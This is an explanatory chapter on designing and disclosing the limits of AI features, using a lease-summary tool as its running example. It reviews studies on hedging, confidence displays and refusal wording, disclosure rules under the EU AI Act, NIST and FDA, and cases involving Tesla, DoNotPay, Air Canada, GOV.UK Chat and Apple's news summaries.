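Small changes in phrasing can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses, and small differences between phrases mean little. The task was also a simulation without real model answers. Still, a hedge that makes people reject nearly every answer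 would do harm if most of those answers were right.

Hedges had a milder effect in an experiment by Kim et al. (2024). Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites the experiment when it suggests phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Kim et al. gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong, with links to sources. Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers. One group's hedges were in the first person, and the other's were in general terms such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

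| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges significantly improved accuracy. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped by getting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A hedge raised their accuracy from about 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. The participants who tried to correct GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 could draw only on their own knowledge, which may be why better warnings did not improve their answers.

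The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, lowering their average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Even with hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI, though the AI was wrong half the time, which is a harsh test. Eight questions are also too few to show whether people would learn to ignore random hedges, as the aircraft crew in the earlier example learned to ignore false alarms. Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises makers to test them with their own users.

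A maker can also remove doubtful statements instead of marking them. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, showed 148 people answers that contained some false statements. Some versions highlighted the doubtful parts or the reliable ones. Others deleted the doubtful parts or made them vaguer, for example by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the AI more when it deleted the doubtful parts or made them vaguer, and they thought the answers were just as good.

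That extra trust may have been deserved, because human annotators had already identified the false statements. An automatic detector would delete some true statements and leave some false ones, which the user would see without warning. Vagueness is also less useful in a lease than in a biography. A notice period of "several weeks" could make the tenant miss a deadline, so an empty field with a page number would be safer.

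### Numbers beside each answer

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of performance information in one experiment. Its 272 participants guessed whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, based on details such as age, education and working hours. One group worked alone, and four groups saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The first of these saw only the predictions. The second was also told the AI's overall accuracy, and the third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. The fourth saw both the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people (for example, 82.5%). Everyone had ten practice cases and found out after each case whether they were right.

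The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose the cases so that the confidence and similar-case figures were below 80% for half of these errors, which gave people a useful warning. For the other half the figures were above 80%, which was misleading.

The last three columns of the table compare the odds of following the AI with the odds in the group that saw only predictions. If that group followed 80% of a set of predictions, its odds would be 4 to 1. Doubling those odds to 8 to 1 would mean following 89%.

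| What people saw | Score | AI right | AI wrong, useful warning | AI wrong, misleading figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence in each case | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Only the groups with per-case figures scored significantly higher than people working alone. Their lead over the AI was small. Following every prediction would have given a score of 80%, and the confidence group got about one more case right than that out of 40.

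Low per-case figures made people less likely to follow a wrong prediction, and high ones made them more likely to. Over all eight errors these effects roughly cancelled out, and neither group followed significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw only the predictions. The higher scores came mainly from following more correct predictions. So the figures reduced under-reliance without clearly reducing over-reliance. With a real product, the balance would depend on how many of its errors come with high confidence.

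Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing users the model's accuracy on similar cases calibrates their trust slightly better than showing its confidence. The evidence is weak because the two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled errors, and the confidence group had the higher score. But the similar-case figure is more practical for makers, who can calculate it from test results for each type of lease without access to the model's internal probabilities.

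### Deciding whether to check

Even a perfectly calibrated score leaves the tenant to decide how much risk to accept. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, L the loss if the tenant acts on a wrong one, and c the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error, it is worthwhile when:

- (1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a wrong notice period in an AI lease summary would cost a tenant $1,500 in extra rent, and looking up the clause takes a few minutes that the tenant values at $3. The tenant should check whenever the chance of error is above 0.2%, so a "90% confident" label should prompt a check, though many people would find it reassuring. Confidence scores are more useful to a property manager who has 500 summaries and must choose which 50 to check. For the tenant, the maker should probably replace the percentage with an instruction to check the clause.

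### Making users decide first

A user who has seen the AI's answer may accept it without much thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to counter this, in an experiment where 199 people did a nutrition task. One made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, one showed the suggestion only on request, and one made people wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

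However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may do the least for users who are least inclined to check.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also takes time, because the user does the task and then compares two answers. AI can slow people down even without this step. In the experiment by Kim et al., people spent an average of 2.1 minutes on each question with the AI's unhedged answers and 1.6 minutes without AI.

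Before the contract button shows the rent, end date and notice period, the maker could have it ask the tenant to find them in the lease, with links to the right pages. At a minute each, this would add three minutes. Nobody would use the button if it asked them to summarize the whole lease first. The maker could also limit this step to amended leases or low-confidence figures. The step also lets the maker record the tenant's own first answer, which the strict measure of over-reliance requires.

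Having users decide first works only if they can find an answer on their own. The tenant can look up a notice period but probably can't judge whether clause 9 is legal in Ohio, so the feature should decline to answer that question.

### What a refusal should say

Most research on the wording of refusals concerns harmful requests, not requests outside a product's scope. In the largest user study here, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans imagine asking a chatbot a question for a harmless or harmful reason and rate its reply. The reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal:

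- **Direct refusal:** a flat statement such as "I can't answer that."
- **Explanation:** a refusal with a reason.
- **Redirection:** a refusal with an offer of related help.
- **Partial compliance:** general information that leaves out the specifics, without any statement that the chatbot is refusing.

People liked full answers best, partial compliance second, and direct refusals least. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did. Refusals that gave an explanation rated slightly higher than those that redirected the user, especially on transparency.

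The maker of a lease feature should not copy the reply that people in the study liked best. A tenant who asks about clause 9 and receives three general paragraphs on tenancy law may take them as a sign that the clause is fine. The study measured how people felt about the replies, not whether they noticed that part of the answer was missing, so a vague reply may be popular because it hides the feature's limit.

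Do and Geyer describe a 2024 study by Wester et al. in which a refusal that offered another topic left users less frustrated and more satisfied than a refusal alone. This finding and the results for explanations support designing features to state the limit, give the reason and suggest a next step.

When a system refuses a request, it has to give the right reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of reason: the system lacks an ability, its rules forbid the request, or the request is ethically wrong. They collected 3,200 replies from 16 models to harmful requests and found that most of the models mainly gave ethical reasons. They argue that this can make users feel ashamed or provoked, though they did not test users' reactions.

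An ethical reason would be absurd for the question about Ohio law, since the tenant has done nothing wrong. A claimed lack of ability would be misleading, because the underlying model could easily write an answer. The actual reason is that the maker limited the feature to summaries. A refusal could read:

> This button only summarizes leases. It doesn't check whether a clause is legal, because we haven't tested it for legal questions. A tenants' advice service can check this for you. Clause 9 is on page 6.

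Other failures require different messages:

| Problem | What the message should say | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The question is out of scope | The button only summarizes leases | Contact a tenants' advice service |
| A page is missing | The file goes from page 6 to page 8 | Upload page 7 |
| Two clauses conflict | Clauses 4 and 12 give different notice periods | Ask the landlord in writing which one applies |

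A feature can also overstate its conclusions when answering a question within its scope. For *Designing KRIYA*, Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 college students who had tried KRIYA, a prototype wellbeing assistant. It suggested reasons for changes in step counts and sleep, such as a day of long meetings. Some students trusted it more when it showed its reasoning and presented its conclusions as guesses, and one said, "It's fine if it's not right all the time."

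The students trusted KRIYA less when it went beyond its evidence. One said it started to "feel weird" when the assistant brought up things the student had given it no information about. Another worried that misreading the step count would give a wrong picture of the whole day. But one student wished it would answer any question.

This is a small qualitative study with invented data and scripted conversations, so it can't show how common these reactions are or whether they would change what people do. It does suggest that the lease feature's summary can say the lease allows a rent increase in March, but should not add that the landlord probably plans one.

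### When to hand off

Suppose a housing charity offers the lease feature and has an adviser who can review some of its answers. In the earlier example with 100 notice periods, the charity could send the adviser the 40 low-confidence answers. This would catch 12 of the 24 errors, and the other 28 reviews would confirm correct answers. Recalibrating the scores to 80% and 70% would not help, because the same 40 answers would go to the adviser. The charity needs a score that ranks wrong answers lower.

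The charity should hand tenants over to a person for reasons besides low model confidence. A tenant who mentions an eviction hearing tomorrow needs a person even if the model's confidence is 99%, because a mistake would do serious harm and the tenant has little time to discover it. The charity should also hand over a tenant who keeps rewording the same question, since another automatic answer is unlikely to help.

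The adviser should receive the question, the relevant clause and whatever the feature has already found, so that the tenant doesn't have to start again. The feature should send these only with the tenant's permission, because a lease contains private information. One of the KRIYA students was happy to share steps and sleep data but hesitant about anything more personal.

A hand-off also requires someone to be available. If the adviser is away until Monday, the message should say so and give an alternative for urgent cases, so that a tenant with a Friday deadline doesn't wait.

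Zheng and colleagues ended each exchange after one reply, so their ratings don't show whether a well-worded refusal gets people to the help they need. The charity could measure this by counting how many tenants contact the adviser after a refusal, how many leave, and how many reword the question until the feature answers. The last group deserves particular attention because those tenants may rely on an answer the feature wasn't meant to give.

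## Product names, documentation and legal duties to disclose limits

The contract button's maker can warn tenants only about weaknesses it knows of. It can find some by testing, but it depends on the company that developed the underlying model to tell it about others. If a housing charity offers the button on its website, the charity also has to pass the warnings on. Most of this information is in documents that tenants never open. Tenants do see the product's name and advertising, which can suggest that the button doesn't have these weaknesses.

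### How a known limit gets lost

Suppose the model's developer reports in a technical paper that the model misreads 4% of figures in scanned documents. The button's maker reads the paper, runs its own tests and finds, as in the earlier example, that about 1 in 5 summaries of leases with an amendment leave out an important term. It includes that figure in its instructions to the charity. The charity wants a tidy web page, so it writes "AI can make mistakes" under the button. All three have told the truth, but the tenant does not learn about the problem with amended leases.

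Only the maker could have produced the figure tenants need, because the developer never tested leases. Repeating the 4% would have made the button look far safer than it is. The charity may also know things the maker doesn't, such as how many of its clients have amended leases.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to help companies that build on them understand the models' capabilities and limitations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The minimum contents of this documentation, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, include a general description of the model but not error rates, so a company building on the model may still have to measure those itself.

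### Intended-use statements, model cards and system cards

An intended-use statement names the task, the users and the conditions that a product is designed for. It is more useful if it also names uses to avoid. The contract button's could read:

> This feature is for tenants who want a summary of a typed residential lease in English. It is not intended for commercial leases or for deciding whether a clause is legal.

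A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and usually states the model's limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their template covers intended and out-of-scope uses, training and testing data, measured performance, ethical considerations and caveats. They wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups and conditions. For an AI feature that handles contracts, this could mean reporting performance on amended leases separately.

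Developers often leave a model's limits out of its documentation. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

A system card covers a whole deployed system, including its safety measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) is a typical example, although OpenAI has since released newer models. It describes a fast model, a model that reasons at length, and a router that chooses between them. It also reports tests for factual errors, flattery, deception, resistance to misuse and dangerous capabilities. On prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, the fast model's rate of factual errors was 26% lower than that of the older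 GPT-4o, and the reasoning model's was 65% lower than that of its predecessor, o3.

Those figures help a company decide whether to upgrade, but they are much less useful to the maker of a lease feature. If an older model gets 10% of its factual claims wrong, a 26% reduction still leaves 7.4% wrong, and neither number measures how often a summary omits a clause. The card would be even less useful to a tenant, since it is written for researchers, regulators and companies that build on the model.

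### What the rules require, and of whom

Besides the AI Act, two American sources of rules deal directly with limits: the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) labeling rules for medical devices, including those that use AI.

| Rule | Who provides the information | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
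|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Companies that build on them | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Makers of high-risk systems | Organizations that use them | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST framework | Any organization that adopts it | People who build, deploy or oversee the system | Voluntary |
| FDA labeling rules | Makers of medical devices | Clinicians, for prescription devices | In force |

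Article 13 is the most detailed of these on performance. It covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must include:

- the system's intended purpose
- the level of accuracy the maker has tested and that users can expect, with the metrics
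- known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy
- risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from intended use or foreseeable misuse
- the measures that let people oversee the system

When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. A maker that followed Article 13 for the contract button would have to mention amended leases, because they are known to make the summaries less accurate.

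But the maker would not have to tell the tenant about the feature's limits. The instructions are for "deployers", and the definition in SpringLex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The charity would get the instructions and could keep them to itself. A button that summarizes leases for tenants probably isn't high-risk anyway, in which case Article 13 would not apply to its maker.

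The duty has also been delayed. High-risk obligations were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the law's Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys and lifts.

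The delay occurred partly because the technical standards were late. A maker that follows an official harmonized standard is legally presumed to comply. As of October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so makers preparing for Article 13 had little official guidance on how to measure and state accuracy.

The AI Act requires much less disclosure to the public. Under Article 50, people must generally be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This notice doesn't explain where the system fails, and in the chatbot experiment described earlier, a banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect.

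Two items in the first version of the NIST framework, from January 2023, deal with documenting a system's limits. Under MAP 2.2, organizations should document a system's "knowledge limits" and how people may use and oversee its output. Under MAP 3.3, they should specify and document its "targeted application scope", based on what it can do and where they will use it. For the contract button, following MAP 3.3 would produce the intended-use statement above, and following MAP 2.2 would produce the warning about amendments. Both items are voluntary, and the documentation is for the people who manage the system, so it need not reach users.

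Under FDA rules, a device's intended use is what its maker objectively intends, which the FDA can judge from labeling, advertising and product design as well as formal statements. If a company calls its software a general wellness tool but advertises that it detects melanoma, the advertising is evidence of an intended medical use.

In the US, medical devices sold to the public need directions that a layperson can follow to use them safely. Prescription devices are exempt if their labeling gives licensed practitioners the information they need, including hazards and precautions. In a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA suggested that makers also describe performance and known limitations, and included an example model card. Most of this information would reach a dermatologist before the patient whose mole the software had assessed. US law also excludes some clinical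 decision software from regulation as a device, on the grounds that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

### Names as claims about capability

Tesla named its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", though drivers had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. From May 2021, its marketing also described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of false advertising in November 2023.

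Tesla initially argued, in part, that the DMV had waited too long to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla said it had used the names openly since 2014 and 2016 and that the agency had implicitly approved them. Tesla also claimed a constitutional right to free speech.

On December 16, 2025, the California DMV rejected Tesla's case and adopted a judge's conclusion that both names were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars. The DMV reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer license suspended for 30 days.

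Tesla complied and avoided suspension. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on February 17 that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

Tesla also sued to overturn the California DMV's decision. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports Tesla's argument that everyone who bought or used the features had been told clearly and repeatedly that the cars could not drive themselves. Tesla added that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla also complained that the agency never showed that Californians were actually confused.

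Tesla has a point about the missing evidence, but researchers have studied the question outside court. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, published a survey that gave more than 2,000 drivers only the names of five driver-assistance systems. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with at most 33% for each of the other four.

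The drivers in the survey saw no warnings, so it isolates the effect of the name well but can't test Tesla's argument about warnings. The same institute later surveyed about 600 regular users of such systems. Among Autopilot users, 42% said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as did 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise but only 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The warnings had evidently not convinced everyone. The name can't be the whole explanation, since "Super Cruise" sounds less autonomous than "Autopilot". Super Cruise lets people take their hands off the wheel on some roads, which may have led its users to expect too much.

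Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, described the same system to 90 people, calling it "AutonoDrive" for one group and "DriveAssist" for the other. The AutonoDrive group's introduction stressed the system's abilities, while the DriveAssist group's stressed its limits. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 11% in the DriveAssist group. Because the introductions differed too, the experiment can't show the effect of the name alone.

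"Autopilot" suggests that the machine can do the job by itself, while "nurse" only names a field. This may explain why these results differ from those of the study in which calling a chatbot an "AI nurse" didn't make it seem more competent than ChatGPT. If so, "AutoLawyer" would be a riskier name for the lease feature than "Lease Assistant". "Summarize this contract" is safer than either because it describes the task without implying how well the feature does it.

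Private customers can find it harder than a regulator to win a case about such claims. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court blocked Tesla customers in California from suing as a class. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so because there wasn't enough proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court didn't decide whether Tesla had misled anyone.

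### Unsupported claims of expertise

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, finalized a settlement with the company over that claim. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, alleges that the company promised "ironclad" demand letters and tailored legal documents but never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer. According to the complaint, the company had not hired lawyers to check the quality of the legal features, and its employees had not tested most of those features.

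According to the complaint, when a customer wanted to sue for assault, DoNotPay's chatbot prompted them for a short phrase about the incident, then invited further questions or concerns. It replied to anything they typed with the same irrelevant message about profile settings. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of a lawsuit. At times DoNotPay also advertised features that didn't exist, including one for residential leases.

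A disclaimer would not have fixed DoNotPay's claims, because the company had no test results to base one on. The FTC's settlement order therefore bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests carried out by qualified people and accepted by the profession. In a reply to public comments, the FTC explained that this covers claims about any professional service, not only legal ones. DoNotPay also had to pay $193,000 and email people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the case.

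DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, so no court ruled on them. Its spokesperson said the complaint concerned long-discontinued services and a few hundred customers, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

The order still allows modest products. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024), then one of the FTC's five commissioners, supported the case as an ordinary application of rules on honest business. He doubted that the public would benefit from aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly against a company that built an accurate system for legal work or "honestly advertise[d] a system that provides something less". A button that only summarizes leases fits the second description.

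The order restricts what DoNotPay can claim, but it doesn't require the company to publish a list of cases in which its documents fail. US law can treat a misleading omission as deception, but a company that makes few claims about its product has little to substantiate. The FTC has continued to bring cases over false claims, and in August 2026 it finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "active listening" marketing service that they had presented as AI-powered (FTC, 2026).

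### Who answers for a wrong answer

The Air Canada case tested whether a company can avoid responsibility for its chatbot by giving the correct information elsewhere. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of $1,630.36, and the airline later refused a refund.

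In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an argument it called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also found that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

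The tribunal also rejected the argument about the link. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't, and Air Canada didn't explain why customers should check one against the other. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

The question about fares was one an airline's chatbot should answer, so keeping the chatbot within its scope would not have prevented the error. The contract button's maker could be in the same position if the button reported a 30-day notice period and the lease said 60. A link to the clause would help the tenant check, but under the tribunal's reasoning it might not protect the maker.

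The decision leaves open whether a well-drafted contract term could have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on its terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. The tribunal also didn't consider a chatbot that carried a prominent warning. Such a warning might make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on the answer, and claimants must show that their reliance was reasonable. The case is also a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, but still advises companies to warn consumers about their tools' limits.

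### Whether mandatory disclosure helps

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that people seldom read or use the information that the law requires companies to give them. They think lawmakers favor disclosure because it looks helpful and costs governments little. The evidence on reading largely supports them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license agreement.

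In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 university students sign up for an invented social network. When offered a quicker way to join, 74% skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this.

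Those documents were long and mostly irrelevant to what the readers wanted to do, so people might pay more attention to two sentences about amended leases. But suppose the maker put its warning in a document that 26% of tenants opened, the same share as the students who opened the privacy policy. Even if all of those tenants understood the warning and checked their amendments perfectly, they would catch only about 5 of the 20 faulty summaries of amended leases in the earlier example.

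Disclosure can also shift responsibility. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organizations that use high-risk systems must follow the maker's instructions, so a limit the maker writes down can become their duty. That is reasonable for a hospital with trained staff and a purchasing department, but much less so for a tenant who can't negotiate the terms or test the button. The Air Canada decision and the Tesla case both limit this shift, since neither the airline's correct page nor the carmaker's repeated warnings excused the misleading message that customers saw first.

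The best argument for mandatory disclosure is that it helps even if users never read it. A maker that has to publish an accuracy figure for amended leases has to test its product on them, and may then fix the problem before announcing it. The published figure also gives a regulator or a court something to compare with the advertising, which the FTC lacked in DoNotPay's case because the company had run so few tests.

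A single professional reader can also protect many users. If the charity's manager reads that the button often fails on amended leases, the manager can send all amended leases to the charity's adviser. An adviser who spotted every omission would catch all 20 faulty summaries, even if no tenant had read about the button's limits. A law that gives this information to deployers is therefore more useful than it first appears, provided that it also makes them act on it. A tenant who uses the button at home has no such manager, so the maker has to put the warning on the screen or stop accepting amended leases.

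## Deciding how narrow a feature should be and changing it after release

If the contract button stopped accepting amended leases, it would produce no more faulty summaries of them. The tenants would still have leases to sign, though, and some would sign without reading the amendment. The maker can't tell whether turning these tenants away helps them without comparing the button with what they would do instead. The same comparison applies to every type of request, and the maker can build a procedure around it:

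1. List the types of request people are likely to make, including unwelcome ones.
2. For each type, estimate the demand, the error rate and the cost of an error.
3. Estimate how well users would do without the feature.
4. Set the accuracy each type must reach, and leave out those that fall short.
5. Release the feature to a limited group.
6. Check samples of real answers, then widen the scope, narrow it or withdraw the feature.

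### When a request type belongs in scope

Let p be the chance that the feature answers correctly, B the benefit of a right answer, H the harm of a wrong one, and V the average value of what users would do otherwise. A request type belongs in scope when the expected benefit minus the expected harm is greater than V:

- p × B − (1 − p) × H > V

Solving for p gives the accuracy the feature needs:

- p > (V + H) / (B + H)

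H is an average that includes errors users catch in time, so a link to the relevant clause can lower H even if the model makes just as many mistakes.

Suppose a housing charity is considering two types of question for its lease feature: finding a term and judging whether a clause is legal. The request counts and accuracy rates below come from the earlier error-rate example, which was invented, and the dollar figures are invented too.

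| | Finding a term | Judging legality |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, out of 1,000 | 300 | 200 |
| Feature's accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| Benefit of a right answer | $20 | $200 |
| Harm of a wrong answer | $100 | $1,000 |
| Feature's value per request | $14 | −$160 |
| Value of the alternative | $6.40 | $0 |
| Accuracy needed | 89% | 83% |

Without the feature, tenants would look for the term themselves. They would be right 97% of the time but spend $10 worth of time, which makes their own search worth $6.40. The feature makes slightly more errors than tenants do, but it belongs in scope because the time it saves is worth more than the extra errors cost.

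Suppose that when the feature declines tenants' legal questions, 80% of the tenants see the charity's adviser, who is right 95% of the time and spends $40 worth of time on each request. The other 20% guess, and half of them guess right. Seeing the adviser is worth $100 per request and guessing is worth −$400, so declining is worth zero on average. Answering these questions would leave tenants $160 worse off per request than declining them, or $32,000 over 200 requests.

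That result depends on tenants reaching the adviser. If more than about 52% of them guessed instead, the feature would do less harm by answering, even at 70% accuracy. The charity therefore needs to know what tenants do after a refusal before it decides which questions the feature should decline.

It also needs enough tests. If the feature found the right term in 95 of 100 tests, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, so it might only just qualify. After release, the charity could check 100 of these answers each month and suspend this type of answer if 11 or more are wrong. With a true accuracy of 95%, chance errors would trigger a suspension about once every seven years. If accuracy fell to 85%, each monthly check would have a 90% chance of catching the drop.

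A company that considers only its own interests may make a feature narrower than is best for users. It may have to compensate someone for a wrong answer, as Air Canada did, but it seldom has to compensate someone who was harmed because the feature refused to answer.

### GOV.UK Chat's staged release

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) has published several of these figures for GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions using only guidance from the government's website. It covers subjects from passports to pensions but does not give advice. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal test phases in which colleagues tried to make the system misbehave. GDS then tried it with a dozen users and invited 1,000 more to use it.

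Nearly 70% of users in that late 2023 test found the answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied, according to Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). But the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK, so GDS held back a general release and aimed its next pilot at people running businesses.

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the results of that web pilot, which had 10,136 users, and a later pilot with 641 users of the GOV.UK phone app. GDS's own work and better underlying models had raised accuracy from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90%. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied.

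Those ratings are almost the same as in 2023, although the answers had become much more accurate. The survey had only 45 responses, so the 73% could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 84%, and the two groups of users differed. Still, a maker that relied only on user ratings to decide when to widen access would have had little reason to wait in 2023.

The assistant also left some in-scope questions unanswered, sometimes because users had worded them ambiguously. GDS had it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, out of 100 in-scope questions about 79 get a fully accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none. Many of the flawed answers cover only part of the question. They count as flawed because GDS considers an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance.

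The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the assistant to all app users on March 26, 2026 without publicizing it. By the official launch on May 14, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026). GDS reported the same level of performance as in the pilot but gave no new accuracy figure.

An outside test suggests that the assistant may be less accurate on tax, one of the subjects users ask about most, than it is on average. LITRG, a British group that campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, asked it common tax questions in May and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The assistant said that no capital gains tax would be due on giving a house to a sister, but the tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90%,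 though its sample was small. To apply the scope rule, GDS would need a separate accuracy figure for tax, and probably for different kinds of tax question.

In August 2026 GDS still described the assistant as experimental. It was available only in the app, with tests on the main website planned for later in the year.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple withdrew AI notification summaries from one category of apps and kept them in the others. The feature can combine several notifications from an iPhone app into one sentence. In December 2024, a summary of BBC alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the feature also garbled headlines from Sky News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

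In January 2025, Apple first promised to make the AI's role clearer. After critics said this wasn't enough, Apple turned off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps but displayed them in italics.

The scope rule supports treating news differently, even if the error rate is the same for every app. Someone who gets a wrong summary of a group chat will probably open the chat and see the mistake. A false headline under the BBC's logo can mislead people who never open the story. The benefit of summarizing news is also small, because a headline is already a summary and reading the original takes seconds. If the harm from a false headline is 500 times the benefit of an accurate summary, the summaries need to be more than 99.8% accurate to be worth showing.

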